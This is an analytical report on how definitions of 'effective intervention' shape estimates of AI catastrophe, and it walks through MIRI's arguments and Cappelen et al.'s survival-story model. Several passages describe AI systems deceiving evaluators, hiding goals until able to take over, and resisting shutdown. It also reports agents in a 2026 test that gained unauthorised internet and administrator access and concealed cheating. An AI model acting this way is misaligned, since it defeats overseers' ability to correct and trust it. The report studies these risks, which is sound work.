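# What counts as meaningful risk reduction from AI, and how the threshold shapes estimates of catastrophe

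## Which catastrophes and which interventions are at issue?

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, aim to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most mental work. Some researchers think such systems could wipe out humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Others find this implausible. Arguments for the first view usually include a condition such as "unless there is an effective intervention". Estimating the likelihood of catastrophe therefore requires knowing what would count as an effective intervention and how likely one is.

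Suppose Ada and Ben both accept that if companies build superhuman AI with today's methods, catastrophe follows unless there is an effective intervention. Ada takes "effective intervention" to mean an international ban backed by inspectors. She doubts that governments will ever agree on one, so she concludes that catastrophe is likely. Ben would settle for outside audits and some extra months of safety work at the leading company. He expects both, so he concludes that catastrophe is unlikely. Ada and Ben disagree about how much it takes to make AI safe, but they can accept the same claim because it doesn't specify which interventions are effective.

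Both readings exist in print. They differ in their threshold, which is how strong a measure must be before an author counts it as an effective intervention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that now works mostly on policy, takes the strict reading and sets a high threshold in *The Problem*, where it describes human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not step in to halt development. Only a halt would literally meet that condition, though MIRI also uses the looser phrase "aggressive near-term policy response". *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI takeover, has almost no threshold. Its author writes that "every bit of improvement in the situation helps our odds", and adds that this is no reason to relax, since extra effort matters most when the outcome is open.

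Agreeing that AI is dangerous does not settle what to do about it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this point about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's central claim is that catastrophe follows if anyone uses current techniques to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything of strategic importance. To conclude that governments should shut down frontier development now, by treaty, one must also show that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it must come now. On the paper's reading, the book argues for these two claims far less fully than for its central one.

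### Extinction, disempowerment and takeover

In this report, "catastrophe" means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future because of AI. According to *Levels of Doom*, a forum post about the vocabulary, people use "doom" more loosely, to mean either extinction or disempowerment, and don't specify when to judge the outcome. Many people also feel disempowered already but think they are fine, so the word "disempowerment" does not alarm them.

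*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. Extinction means that every living human has died. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people live in material comfort. Irreversible collapse doesn't fit neatly under the definition of catastrophe above, because the survivors might still govern what is left to them. It is counted as a catastrophe below only where a source counts it as one.

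Predicting extinction also takes more argument than predicting disempowerment, because it requires explaining why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some would adapt to almost anything. Since extinction is one kind of catastrophe, a person's probability of extinction can never exceed their probability of catastrophe, and may be well below it.

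Takeover is one route to either outcome. In a takeover, AI systems act on their own to gain control against the wishes of the people who are supposed to direct them. In slower routes, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count misuse by malicious people, war between great powers and a permanent authoritarian regime as other large dangers. A permanent dictatorship would be dreadful, but it falls outside catastrophe as defined here because some humans would remain in charge. The choice of which dangers to count affects how an intervention is judged. Barnett and Scher rate a US government project to dominate AI as low in misuse risk but high in the risks of war, bad lock-in and loss of control, so someone worried mainly about terrorists with bioweapons could call that project a success.

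### Loss of control and misalignment

Loss of control is a broader term than catastrophe, and people disagree about what it means. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence with over 100 contributing experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, defines it more broadly in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), as any case in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

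Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the competing definitions and found one in a US Senate bill that is broader still: an AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended can qualify. They then placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales. Severity covers how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence covers how hard it is to stop the harm. From this they drew three degrees:

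- Deviation does some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in extinction.

Only the strict degree of loss of control amounts to catastrophe. Stix and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of their scheme because its nature is so uncertain. A forecast or statute about "loss of control" may therefore concern anything from a nuisance to human extinction, and any number attached to it means little unless readers know which outcomes it covers.

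Most accounts of how people might lose control of AI begin with alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. According to the UN panel's brief, quoted in the Common Dreams news article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, a system that gives wrong answers out of ignorance improves as it becomes more competent, but a misaligned system may get worse because it pursues the wrong goal more skilfully.

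Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Developers may train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without improving the answers. A system may also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

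Bengio and colleagues think severe loss of control would require capability, propensity and opportunity. A system would need to be able to hide its behaviour from overseers, carry out long plans in the real world and defeat attempts to stop it. It would also need a propensity to use those abilities against human control, either because someone directs it to or because it is misaligned. A misaligned system might resist shutdown, for instance, because shutdown would end its pursuit of its goal. Opportunity depends on what people connect the system to, such as power grids, cloud computing and financial systems, and what they permit it to do there. Commercial and strategic competition pushes them to permit more. Experts disagree about every part of this account. Some regard extinction as a plausible result, while others reply that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring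 will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs, mostly in laboratories, of the abilities that loss of control would require, but were not capable enough to cause it. A few months later AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks on their own, broke into the platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, gained internet and administrator access without permission, and concealed attempts to cheat on the test.

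Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now occurred together in a real system. That undercuts the objection that such behaviour appears only in contrived experiments, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. People halted the incident, and the first lesson the panel drew was the mundane one that cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat its uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

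### Five levels of intervention

An intervention is any deliberate political, corporate or technical measure meant to make catastrophe less likely. Authors differ over when it should come and how strong it should be. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a "checkpoints" argument, which holds that humanity would have many chances to change course, up to and including pulling the plug on a hostile machine. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise put "failure of effective intervention" late in their illustrative chain of events, after the harm has begun to spread. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a MIRI proposal, calls for a stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

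The five levels below all begin before any disaster. They run from the least demanding to the most.

1. Disclosure and audit duties. Developers must report what they are building, what their tests show and what has gone wrong, and outsiders check the reports. The decision to train or release a model stays with the company.
2. Enforceable domestic limits on risk. A government sets a limit, for example on what an AI system may do in a power grid or on how dangerous a model may be at release, and it can block or punish a developer that exceeds the limit.
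3. Spending a lead on safety. Lead time is the time that a developer or country can devote to safety before a rival catches up. A company nine months ahead could spend six of them on alignment research and still release first.
4. A verified slowdown agreement. Rival powers agree to advance AI slowly and together, and each can check that the others comply. Development continues at the agreed pace.
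5. A coordinated halt. States enforce an international stop to the development of more capable AI, with control of chips and research, until they have good reason to think that it can safely resume.

Levels 1 to 3 are partial measures because frontier development continues under each of them. It also continues under level 4, but levels 4 and 5 both require rivals to inspect one another. The levels are ranked by how much they require of governments, not by how much risk they remove. A company that used a long lead well might reduce risk more than a badly enforced domestic limit would. Measures can also be combined, and some proposals don't fit neatly into any level. For example, Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage, without any agreement. They also distinguish a halt from an "off switch", the legal and technical machinery that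 would let the world halt if it chose to. A government could build an off switch while still undecided about a halt.

"Near-wartime" describes the degree of state control over industry, chips and research that levels 4 and 5 may need. In a major war, governments direct factories, ration scarce materials and keep some research secret. To slow or stop AI, they might have to track specialised chips, inspect data centres and forbid certain lines of research. The reason for restricting research is that AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that limiting only one of these would let progress continue through the other. The paper expresses the hope that the research restrictions would barely affect anything outside AI, in which case the wartime comparison would fit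 only the AI industry. The term also does not imply fighting. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt, and lower than in any of their other scenarios, though these ratings are based on their judgement rather than measurement.

### Baseline, conditional, overall and residual risk

Suppose an analyst is considering a slowdown agreement. She believes the probability of catastrophe is 40% without one and 10% if rival powers reach one and it holds. She gives the agreement a 25% chance of coming about and holding.

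Her baseline risk is 40%: the probability of catastrophe if a stated kind of intervention does not happen. Her residual risk is 10%: what remains after the intervention has succeeded on its own terms. (The chance that the agreement collapses is no part of the residual risk. In this example it belongs to the other 75%.) Both figures are conditional estimates, because each assumes something about what people do. Her overall estimate averages over the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

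0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%

All three numbers come from the same beliefs, and she could truthfully give any of them as her probability of AI catastrophe. MIRI's estimate in *The Problem* is conditional, since it assumes that no aggressive policy response comes soon. Comparing it with someone else's overall estimate would mean comparing answers to different questions.

A working agreement cuts her estimate of the risk from 40% to 10%, an absolute reduction of 30 percentage points and a relative reduction of three quarters. The distinction matters most when baselines differ. A colleague whose estimate falls from 4% to 1% agrees with her about the relative reduction but sees an absolute reduction of only 3 points.

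Some authors prefer to express risk as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A risk of 40% is odds of 2 to 3. A measure that halves the odds brings a 40% risk down to 25%, but a 95% risk down only to about 90%. The same improvement in odds therefore looks much smaller in percentage points to someone who starts out nearly certain of catastrophe.

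The threshold for an effective intervention changes the baseline risk. Suppose the analyst's 40% is an average: without a slowdown agreement, she expects a 50% risk if governments impose no audits and a 30% risk if they do, and she thinks the two equally likely. If only an agreement or something stronger counts as an effective intervention, her risk "unless there is an effective intervention" is 40%. If audits count too, it is 50%, because the phrase then means no audits as well as no agreement. Her opinion of AI and her overall estimate of 32.5% are the same in both cases.

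## Does catastrophe follow if no effective intervention is made?

Ada and Ben agreed that superhuman AI leads to catastrophe unless there is an effective intervention. By itself that claim predicts nothing, because it is conditional. A prediction needs two more premises, one on either side of it:

1. Companies or governments will build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. If they do, and nobody makes an effective intervention, it will cause one.
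3. Nobody will make an effective intervention.

Together these claims imply that AI will cause a catastrophe, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. This report calls claim 2 the danger premise, because it concerns how dangerous AI is, and claim 3 the forecast premise, because it predicts what people will do.

Few people are certain of all three claims. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that somebody builds powerful AI, an 80% chance that no effective intervention then follows, and an 80% chance of catastrophe if both happen. The product is about 51%, well below 80%. An overall estimate of catastrophe would also have to include cases where an intervention meets that person's standard for "effective" but still fails to prevent it.

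A coordinated halt works by preventing anyone from building powerful AI, so it would falsify claim 1, the opening premise, as well as the forecast premise. Reading claim 1 as "somebody will build powerful AI unless a deliberate measure stops them" keeps the two premises separate.

### Three meanings of "effective"

On the loosest reading, an effective intervention is anything that prevents the catastrophe. The danger premise is then true by definition, or very nearly, because a catastrophe that nothing prevents will happen. The premise has content only if interventions must be deliberate and good luck doesn't count, in which case it implies that AI won't turn out harmless without anyone's help. The argument therefore depends on the forecast premise, which now means that nobody will do anything that prevents catastrophe. That is almost the same as the conclusion. Supporting it would require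 evidence about every measure that people might try, and pointing out that no treaty is in sight would not be enough.

An author can instead define "effective intervention" as a specific policy, such as an international halt with inspectors in data centres. Evidence could then overturn either premise. The danger premise is false if audits and safety research would be enough to prevent catastrophe, and the forecast premise is false if governments agree to the halt. This is the clearest way to state the argument but also the most demanding, because the author has to explain why every weaker measure would fail.

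"Effective" can also mean reducing the probability of catastrophe by a stated amount, such as at least half. This definition suits partial measures, which seldom promise to remove a danger completely, but it is only informative if the initial risk is known. Halving a 60% risk leaves 30%, which few people would call safe. If the initial risk is 4%, catastrophe is unlikely even if no measure halves it, so the danger premise would be false. Under this definition, two people who agree on every clause of an audit law can still disagree about whether it is effective, because they may disagree about how much audits help.

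It is easy to switch between meanings of "effective intervention" without noticing. The claim that only an intervention that works will save humanity is trivial, but the claim that only a treaty will do so is a bold one about AI. An author who defends the danger premise with the trivial claim, and the forecast premise by pointing to the absence of a treaty, hasn't shown that catastrophe is likely.

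### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that somebody will build powerful AI unless a strong measure stops them, and that people may respond in one of three ways. There is a 0.5 probability that they do nothing that matters, a 0.4 probability that they take partial measures, and a 0.1 probability that they make a strong intervention such as a coordinated halt. The risk of catastrophe is 0.6 with no intervention, 0.3 with a partial one and 0.1 with a strong one. The overall risk is the weighted average:

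0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43

When the same beliefs are put into the premises, strong measures count as effective whether the threshold is high or low, but partial measures count only if it is low.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no effective intervention | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Risk of catastrophe in that case | 0.60 | 0.467 |
| Contribution from the premises (product) | 0.30 | 0.42 |
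| Catastrophe despite an effective intervention | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Overall risk | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Raising the threshold makes the forecast premise much more likely, since it is easier to predict that governments won't agree to a halt than that nobody will do anything useful. But it makes the danger premise less likely, because "no effective intervention" now includes worlds with partial measures, where the risk is only 0.3. This lowers the average risk from 0.6 to 0.467 (0.42 divided by 0.9). The risk attributed to the lack of an effective intervention is 0.42 under the high threshold and 0.30 under the low one. The rest of the total risk comes from worlds where catastrophe happens despite an intervention that meets the threshold.

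In general, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(catastrophe) = P(none) × P(catastrophe | none) + P(some) × P(catastrophe | some)

Here "none" and "some" refer to effective interventions. Moving the threshold moves some worlds from one term to the other and leaves the sum alone. A consistent threshold therefore cannot change the overall estimate. (If an author's high threshold persuades governments to drop partial measures, the estimate does change, but that is because the governments' behaviour has changed.)

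Switching thresholds partway through an argument can badly distort the estimate of catastrophe. On these numbers, someone might correctly say that AI left entirely alone carries a 0.6 risk and that the probability of no halt is 0.9. Multiplying the two gives 0.54, which is too high because it applies the risk of doing nothing to worlds with audits and safety research. The opposite mistake is to multiply the 0.5 probability that people do nothing by the 0.467 risk in the absence of a halt, which gives 0.23 and is too low under either threshold.

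Multiplying 0.9 by 0.6 is legitimate only if partial measures do nothing at all. The risk would then be 0.6 in every world without a strong intervention, and the overall risk would be 0.55. People who demand a shutdown, including Yudkowsky and Soares, more or less believe that partial measures do nothing. The higher figure is justified if they can show this, but setting a high threshold does not show it.

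### Four ways to survive

One way to avoid arguing over the word "effective" is to leave it out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Because there is no "unless" clause, anything that might save humanity has to appear as a way for one of the premises to be false. The three philosophers describe four such "survival stories":

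- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI arrives and some of it has destructive goals, but people reliably catch it and switch it off.

"Extremely powerful" means able to threaten humanity's survival, and the period is a few thousand years. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover AI systems that hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in their personal lives. A permanent regime like that would be a catastrophe as defined earlier, because humans would have lost control of the future.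 The figures below are therefore not strictly comparable with estimates of catastrophe.

Only the cultural plateau is a political intervention. A technical plateau is a fact about nature and doesn't require anyone to act. Alignment and oversight might come from deliberate effort, or alignment might turn out to be easy.

The authors argue against a technical plateau by pointing to AI's rapid recent progress and the talent and money behind it. Performance has improved predictably as developers have spent more on computing power, and once AI reaches roughly human ability, it could help design its successors, each better at designing AI than the last. The danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Sceptics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or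 that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. The authors reply that such obstacles may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh objects that even a technical plateau might not keep people safe. Weaker AI could gradually erode institutions until a shock brings them down, as deregulation reduced banks' reserves before the financial crisis. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would already be powerful enough to rule out a technical plateau. This reply preserves the taxonomy by narrowing the definition of a technical plateau, which makes a plateau less likely than it first sounded.

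The cultural plateau has the highest threshold in this debate. Cappelen and colleagues are looking for a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years, so it must be an equilibrium, meaning that the parties continue to have reason to keep it. The ban might allow today's systems and forbid anything stronger, though that line would be fuzzy. It might instead forbid all machine learning, or even programming languages. Treaties, taboos like the one against human cloning, or controls on specialised chips could help enforce it.

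A ban faces three obstacles. Governments do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, its benefits strongly tempt both governments and companies, and each developer in a race gains by continuing while everyone shares the risk. Delay also makes a ban harder, because people come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest accidents may be the way to overcome these obstacles. The Hindenburg disaster ended the airship industry, and the accident at Three Mile Island did lasting harm to American nuclear power although it injured nobody. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and neither has led to a comparable ban. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that none of their successful precedents has held back a technology for a thousand years.

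This leads them to the awkward conclusion that partial measures, such as safety work that prevents accidents, may make a ban less likely. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technique and destroys humanity. If they are right, more partial measures would lower the 0.1 probability of a strong one in the worked example above. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn any accident that occurs into support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let every accident happen, since a particular accident may do a lot of harm and barely change the odds of a ban.

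Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, take the argument to imply that humanity may need a permanent ban. They doubt that accidents will lead to one. A small accident looks like a glitch that engineers can fix, a huge one may come too late, and a misaligned system might behave well until it is strong enough to win, and so give no warning. They would rather use anger over rapid job losses to build support for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues answer that labour unrest has tended to delay automation rather than end it. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the textile industry. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, but that lasting ban did not have to bind rival powers.

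### Alignment and oversight over thousands of years

The alignment story requires only that AI lack a reason to destroy humanity, not that it share human ethics. AI might lack such a reason because it cares only about abstract mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues still think this is hard to achieve. Companies want AI workers that will help them beat competitors, so developers will build in goals that conflict with some people's interests. Almost any goal requires energy and computing power, which humans also want, and an AI system may resist human attempts to control it. If a system were indifferent to people and left, its developers would build another that they could profit from.

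Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that these considerations don't show that AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since countries also have clashing goals and want power, yet mostly refrain from wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues have some sympathy with this, but reply that countries deter one another because they can hurt one another, and humans may not be able to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years, war between countries might well cause extinction too. The comparison with countries is therefore reassuring only over a short period, and the argument for catastrophe again depends heavily on the long time horizon. Cappelen and colleagues also say that their challenges are meant to lower the probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail.

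Oversight faces the strictest standard. The authors write that "arbitrarily powerful AI systems require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms". Every mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a tired operator or an off switch that may not work, and small risks accumulate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that overseen AI has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, independently of other years. The total risk is about 3% over 30 years and about 95% over 3,000 years. An annual risk that might be tolerable for a generation therefore makes humanity's destruction very likely over the period the authors consider.

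Vredenburgh applies the same kind of arithmetic to regulation. No single new AI system adds enough risk to justify stopping, so a regulator who judges systems one at a time may never stop, even if the whole series is far too dangerous.

The result depends heavily on the risk staying constant. If the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every ten years, the total would be only about 2%, however long humanity lasted. That could happen if people used each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Cappelen and colleagues anticipate this objection. They expect safety and danger to grow unevenly, with new abilities repeatedly appearing before anyone knows how to control them, and enough of these periods would eventually be fatal. They also expect developers to use any safety margin to build something more powerful. Both worries are reasonable, but they are predictions about how people and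 technology will behave, and they don't establish that oversight must be perfect to work.

### Multiplying the layers

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough to save humanity. To find the probability of destruction they multiply four probabilities of failure. They take the chance that there is no technical plateau, then the chance that a ban fails given no technical plateau, then the chance that alignment fails given that both plateaus have failed, and last the chance that oversight fails given that everything else has. (Joe Carlsmith had earlier multiplied a different set of premises in a similar spirit.)

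The paper includes this calculation for five imaginary people. The first four columns of numbers below show the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones fail. The last column, which is not in the paper but follows from its figures, shows the risk if there is no lasting ban.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed | Risk without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
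| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The cultural plateau fan's overall estimate is 47.9%, against a baseline risk of 68.4%. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more useful for making decisions than the unconditional probability. The unconditional probability already includes a guess about which strategy people will choose, and a decision-maker is still trying to make that choice.

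The paper makes two numerical errors. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%, it puts the probability of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be about 32% (0.75 to the fourth power). It also states that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. That is the ratio of their probabilities of destruction, which are 65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. The ratio for survival is about 3.

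The authors' main conclusion, that the risk is significant ("say at least 5%"), doesn't depend on either slip. Someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance must allow at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk under 5%, they would have to be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight. This is a good challenge to anyone who dismisses the danger without saying which story they are relying on. It is weaker against someone who is 95% sure of a technical plateau, since their total cannot exceed 5% even if alignment and oversight are hopeless. To answer that person, the authors must rely on their case against the plateau, which the multiplication does not strengthen.

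Dung argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the method tends to overestimate the risk because it can miss ways to survive. For example, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check even if they are neither aligned nor overseen by humans. Arguments that describe particular routes to destruction tend to underestimate the risk because they can miss other routes. Dung would use survival stories for an upper bound and destruction stories for a lower one, and would treat a lower bound above the upper as a sign of error. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound in principle and are willing to add rival AI systems as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have missed much.

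The estimate is an upper bound only if the probabilities given to the listed stories are not too high. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) gives a reason to think they could be. The best tools for overseeing powerful AI will probably be other AI systems, which are of little use if nobody has worked out how to align them. If half of the 50% chance of successful oversight depends on such tools, that chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed, and the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. (Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.) A similar adjustment for oversight that depends on a ban raises the risk to 10.4%. The formula remains valid because it already uses the chance of oversight given that alignment has failed, but setting that chance at 50% for lack of a better estimate is a mistake.

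Grossi also considers adding a layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving this layer a 50% chance of holding halves the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the layer contains four separate stories at 50% each, the risk drops to 0.39%. So two people who know equally little can differ by a factor of eight because one counts the unknown stories as a single layer and the other counts them as four. The 6.25% figure is best taken as an illustration of how the layers combine.

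### If a ban need last only decades

Under Cappelen and colleagues' scheme, a ban that held for 300 years and then collapsed would count as a failure. This standard is much stricter than the one for a coordinated halt as defined earlier, which has to last only until states have good reason to think that development can safely resume. They say their challenges also apply over shorter periods, but they give no separate figures for those periods.

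If a few decades of safety are enough, one could shorten the horizon and ask for the risk over the next fifty years. The probability of destruction can then only go down, and all four stories become easier to satisfy, because a scientific obstacle, a treaty or a monitoring system has far less time in which to fail. But this is a different question, and its answer will not much reassure someone who cares about what happens after those fifty years.

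The more interesting possibility is that a temporary ban buys time to improve alignment and oversight. Take the cultural plateau fan, who gives a lasting ban a 30% chance if there is no technical plateau. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a further 30% chance of a ban that lasts for decades and then ends, which leaves a 40% chance of no ban at all. Suppose also that researchers use the time well, so that after a temporary ban alignment has a 40% chance instead of 20%, and oversight 30% instead of 10%. The risk after a temporary ban is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. With no ban it is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Allowing for the 5% chance of a technical plateau, the total is:

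0.95 × (0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.72) = 39.3%

The original risk figure of 47.9% was calculated without any credit for the temporary ban. Including the ban lowers the figure by between 8 and 9 percentage points. Mistakenly counting every temporary ban as permanent safety would make the risk appear to fall to 27.4%.

The caveat from the worked example applies here too. The original 20% and 10% are meant to be the chances of alignment and oversight given that a lasting ban has failed. If the cultural plateau fan had already averaged over worlds with a temporary ban when choosing those numbers, the 47.9% already includes the benefit of such bans, and relaxing the requirement would not change it. The estimate improves only if the original numbers ignored temporary bans, which is an easy mistake to make because a layer labelled "failed" suggests that nothing happened.

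A temporary ban could also do harm. Grossi describes a ban under which research loses funding and powerful AI emerges anyway, more slowly and largely by improving itself. People would then face it with outdated methods of control. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that if a ban covered deployment but not research, companies would release very capable systems all at once when governments lifted it, without the gradual real-world testing that might have exposed their faults. If the ban left alignment with a 10% chance and oversight with 5%, the total in the example would rise to 51.7%, worse than the original. Whether a ban of a few decades helps therefore depends mostly on what people do while it lasts.

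### "By default" and "without specific countermeasures"

Some versions of the argument express the condition with the phrase "by default". The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts from the premise that superintelligence is only a matter of time, partly because we should not "by default" expect social or political barriers to it. MIRI describes extinction as the default outcome, but at least states a condition, that governments do not step in. Without a stated condition, readers have to supply a threshold themselves.

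"By default" can mean several things. It might mean "if nobody does anything", which gives a risk of 0.6 in the worked example. It might mean "unless there is a halt", which gives 0.467. Or it might mean "if things go as we expect", which takes into account the measures people will probably take and gives the overall estimate of 0.43. These numbers are invented, and others could give much larger gaps. For example, if partial measures were both likely and very effective, catastrophe could be likely if nobody did anything but very unlikely overall.

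The default also changes over time. Once a government requires audits, the default includes them, so earlier estimates of the default risk no longer apply.

The phrase can also be used to make a claim about who has the burden of proof. Vredenburgh observes that people debating AI usually assume that humanity will survive and look for what could go wrong, whereas *AI Survival Stories* assumes destruction and looks for what could save us. Cappelen and colleagues welcome the change because it puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. Dung thinks that neither side can treat its view as the default. This seems right, because one side's failure to prove its view is not evidence for the other's.

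Dung cites Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* as an example of an argument from misalignment. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The title is more qualified than a bare "by default" because it limits the claim to the easiest path, adds "likely", and implies that ordinary caution may not be enough. But people often share a title on its own, and this one doesn't identify the countermeasures or how strong they must be, so Ada and Ben could both agree with it.

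## Why do some hold that only a coordinated halt would be enough?

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI think a worldwide halt is necessary. They argue that developers who use current methods cannot give a superintelligence the goals they intend, and that they won't get a second try if they fail. A single developer anywhere in the world would be enough to kill everyone. They conclude that measures that let development continue can change when the catastrophe happens but cannot prevent it.

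The claim about goals is based on how developers make AI. *The Problem*, a paper by MIRI, describes modern systems as "grown" rather than designed. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as its developers want, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or change the numbers to give it new goals. MIRI expects such systems to learn the wrong goals, as the coin-collecting agent did, and compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, and one result was a taste for sugar and fat, which used to lead people to nourishing food but now leads them to junk food. MIRI thinks training on human feedback won't correct this problem once people can no longer tell whether an answer is good.

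MIRI thinks engineers can't solve such problems by trial and error, as they usually do, because a misaligned system could pass every test by hiding its goals until it was able to take over. On this view, the first real test would come with the first system able to take over, and if that system were misaligned, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

It doesn't help much if only the careful developers stop, either. MIRI expects a superintelligence to escape the control of whoever builds it, whether that is a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. Oversight in the United States and a few allied countries would leave everyone else free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by MIRI researchers, estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught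 up. A deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

MIRI thinks alignment needs far longer than a short pause would allow. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) called this "better than no moratorium" but declined to sign because the letter asked for too little. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Six months is about one sixtieth of that time, so he thought the pause would leave nearly all of the work undone.

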